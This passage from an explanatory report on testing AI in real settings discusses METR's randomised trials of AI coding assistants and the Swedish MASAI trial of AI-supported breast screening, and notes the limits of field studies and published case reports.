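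The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was often unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test these explanations separately.

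The difference between 56% faster and 19% slower reflects more than the effect of messy conditions. The two experiments also used different tools, programmers and tasks, and the second deliberately recruited people with little need for help.

The result also became out of date quickly. In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up that had started the previous August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

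| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Participants sometimes ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

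The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones that benefit most from AI, so the follow-up may understate the time saved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes recent models as causing "material acceleration", which is a stronger conclusion than the measured times support. METR had also talked to participants and thinks AI likely made developers faster in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

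Surveys are easier to run than trials but less trustworthy. In a May 2026 survey by METR, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by two in March 2026. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and developers in it believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Both results could be right, because the survey's respondents were different people and were asked about value rather than speed, but METR has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

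### Breast screening in Sweden

Before the MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, the software had been trained, validated and tested on more than 200,000 stored mammograms (X-rays of the breast), according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, then tested an AI system on a harder set of stored images, the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. The researchers estimated that the system could have helped radiologists detect up to 19% of these cancers.

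Stored images could not show how radiologists would respond to the software, so the next stage was a randomised trial with 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, the software first estimated the risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist then read mammograms with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

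The researchers checked for harm before the trial was complete. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do with AI.

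Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
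| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than standard reading. It narrowly met that condition, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard reading, so the result depended on a difference of about 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women.

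The result is compatible with the estimate of up to 19% from stored images but too imprecise to confirm it. The trial can't show that the earlier stages caused the good outcome, because nobody ran a version without them. Those stages did give the researchers reason to expect a benefit before changing anyone's care, and the early check limited the harm if they were wrong. The case supports testing under controlled conditions first, but it doesn't show that the first test has to be free of noise, because stored mammograms are real medical images.

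### What field studies can and cannot establish

Field studies can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the delays from slow connections, but many conditions change at once. The Thai clinics differed from the stored-image test in their lighting, workload, internet connections and referral rules. To find out how much the lighting contributed to refusals, researchers would have to photograph the same eyes in bright and dim rooms, with the same camera and operator. DeGrave and colleagues similarly changed only one factor when they swapped the markers without altering the lungs.

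Because METR assigned tasks at random in its first trial, it could attribute the average slowdown to letting developers use AI. But it could not separate the effect of unreliable suggestions from that of the developers' familiarity with their projects. A further experiment could vary one of these while keeping the other fixed.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often systems fail, because people report surprising failures more often than uneventful successes. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems fail in use, and that researchers or journalists write about half of the failures and 5% of the successes. Then 10 of the 14 reports, or 71%, will describe failures, even though 80% of the systems worked. Companies can bias the record the other way by keeping their failures private. A fair estimate would need a list of deployments compiled before anyone knew the results, much like a registry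 of medical trials.
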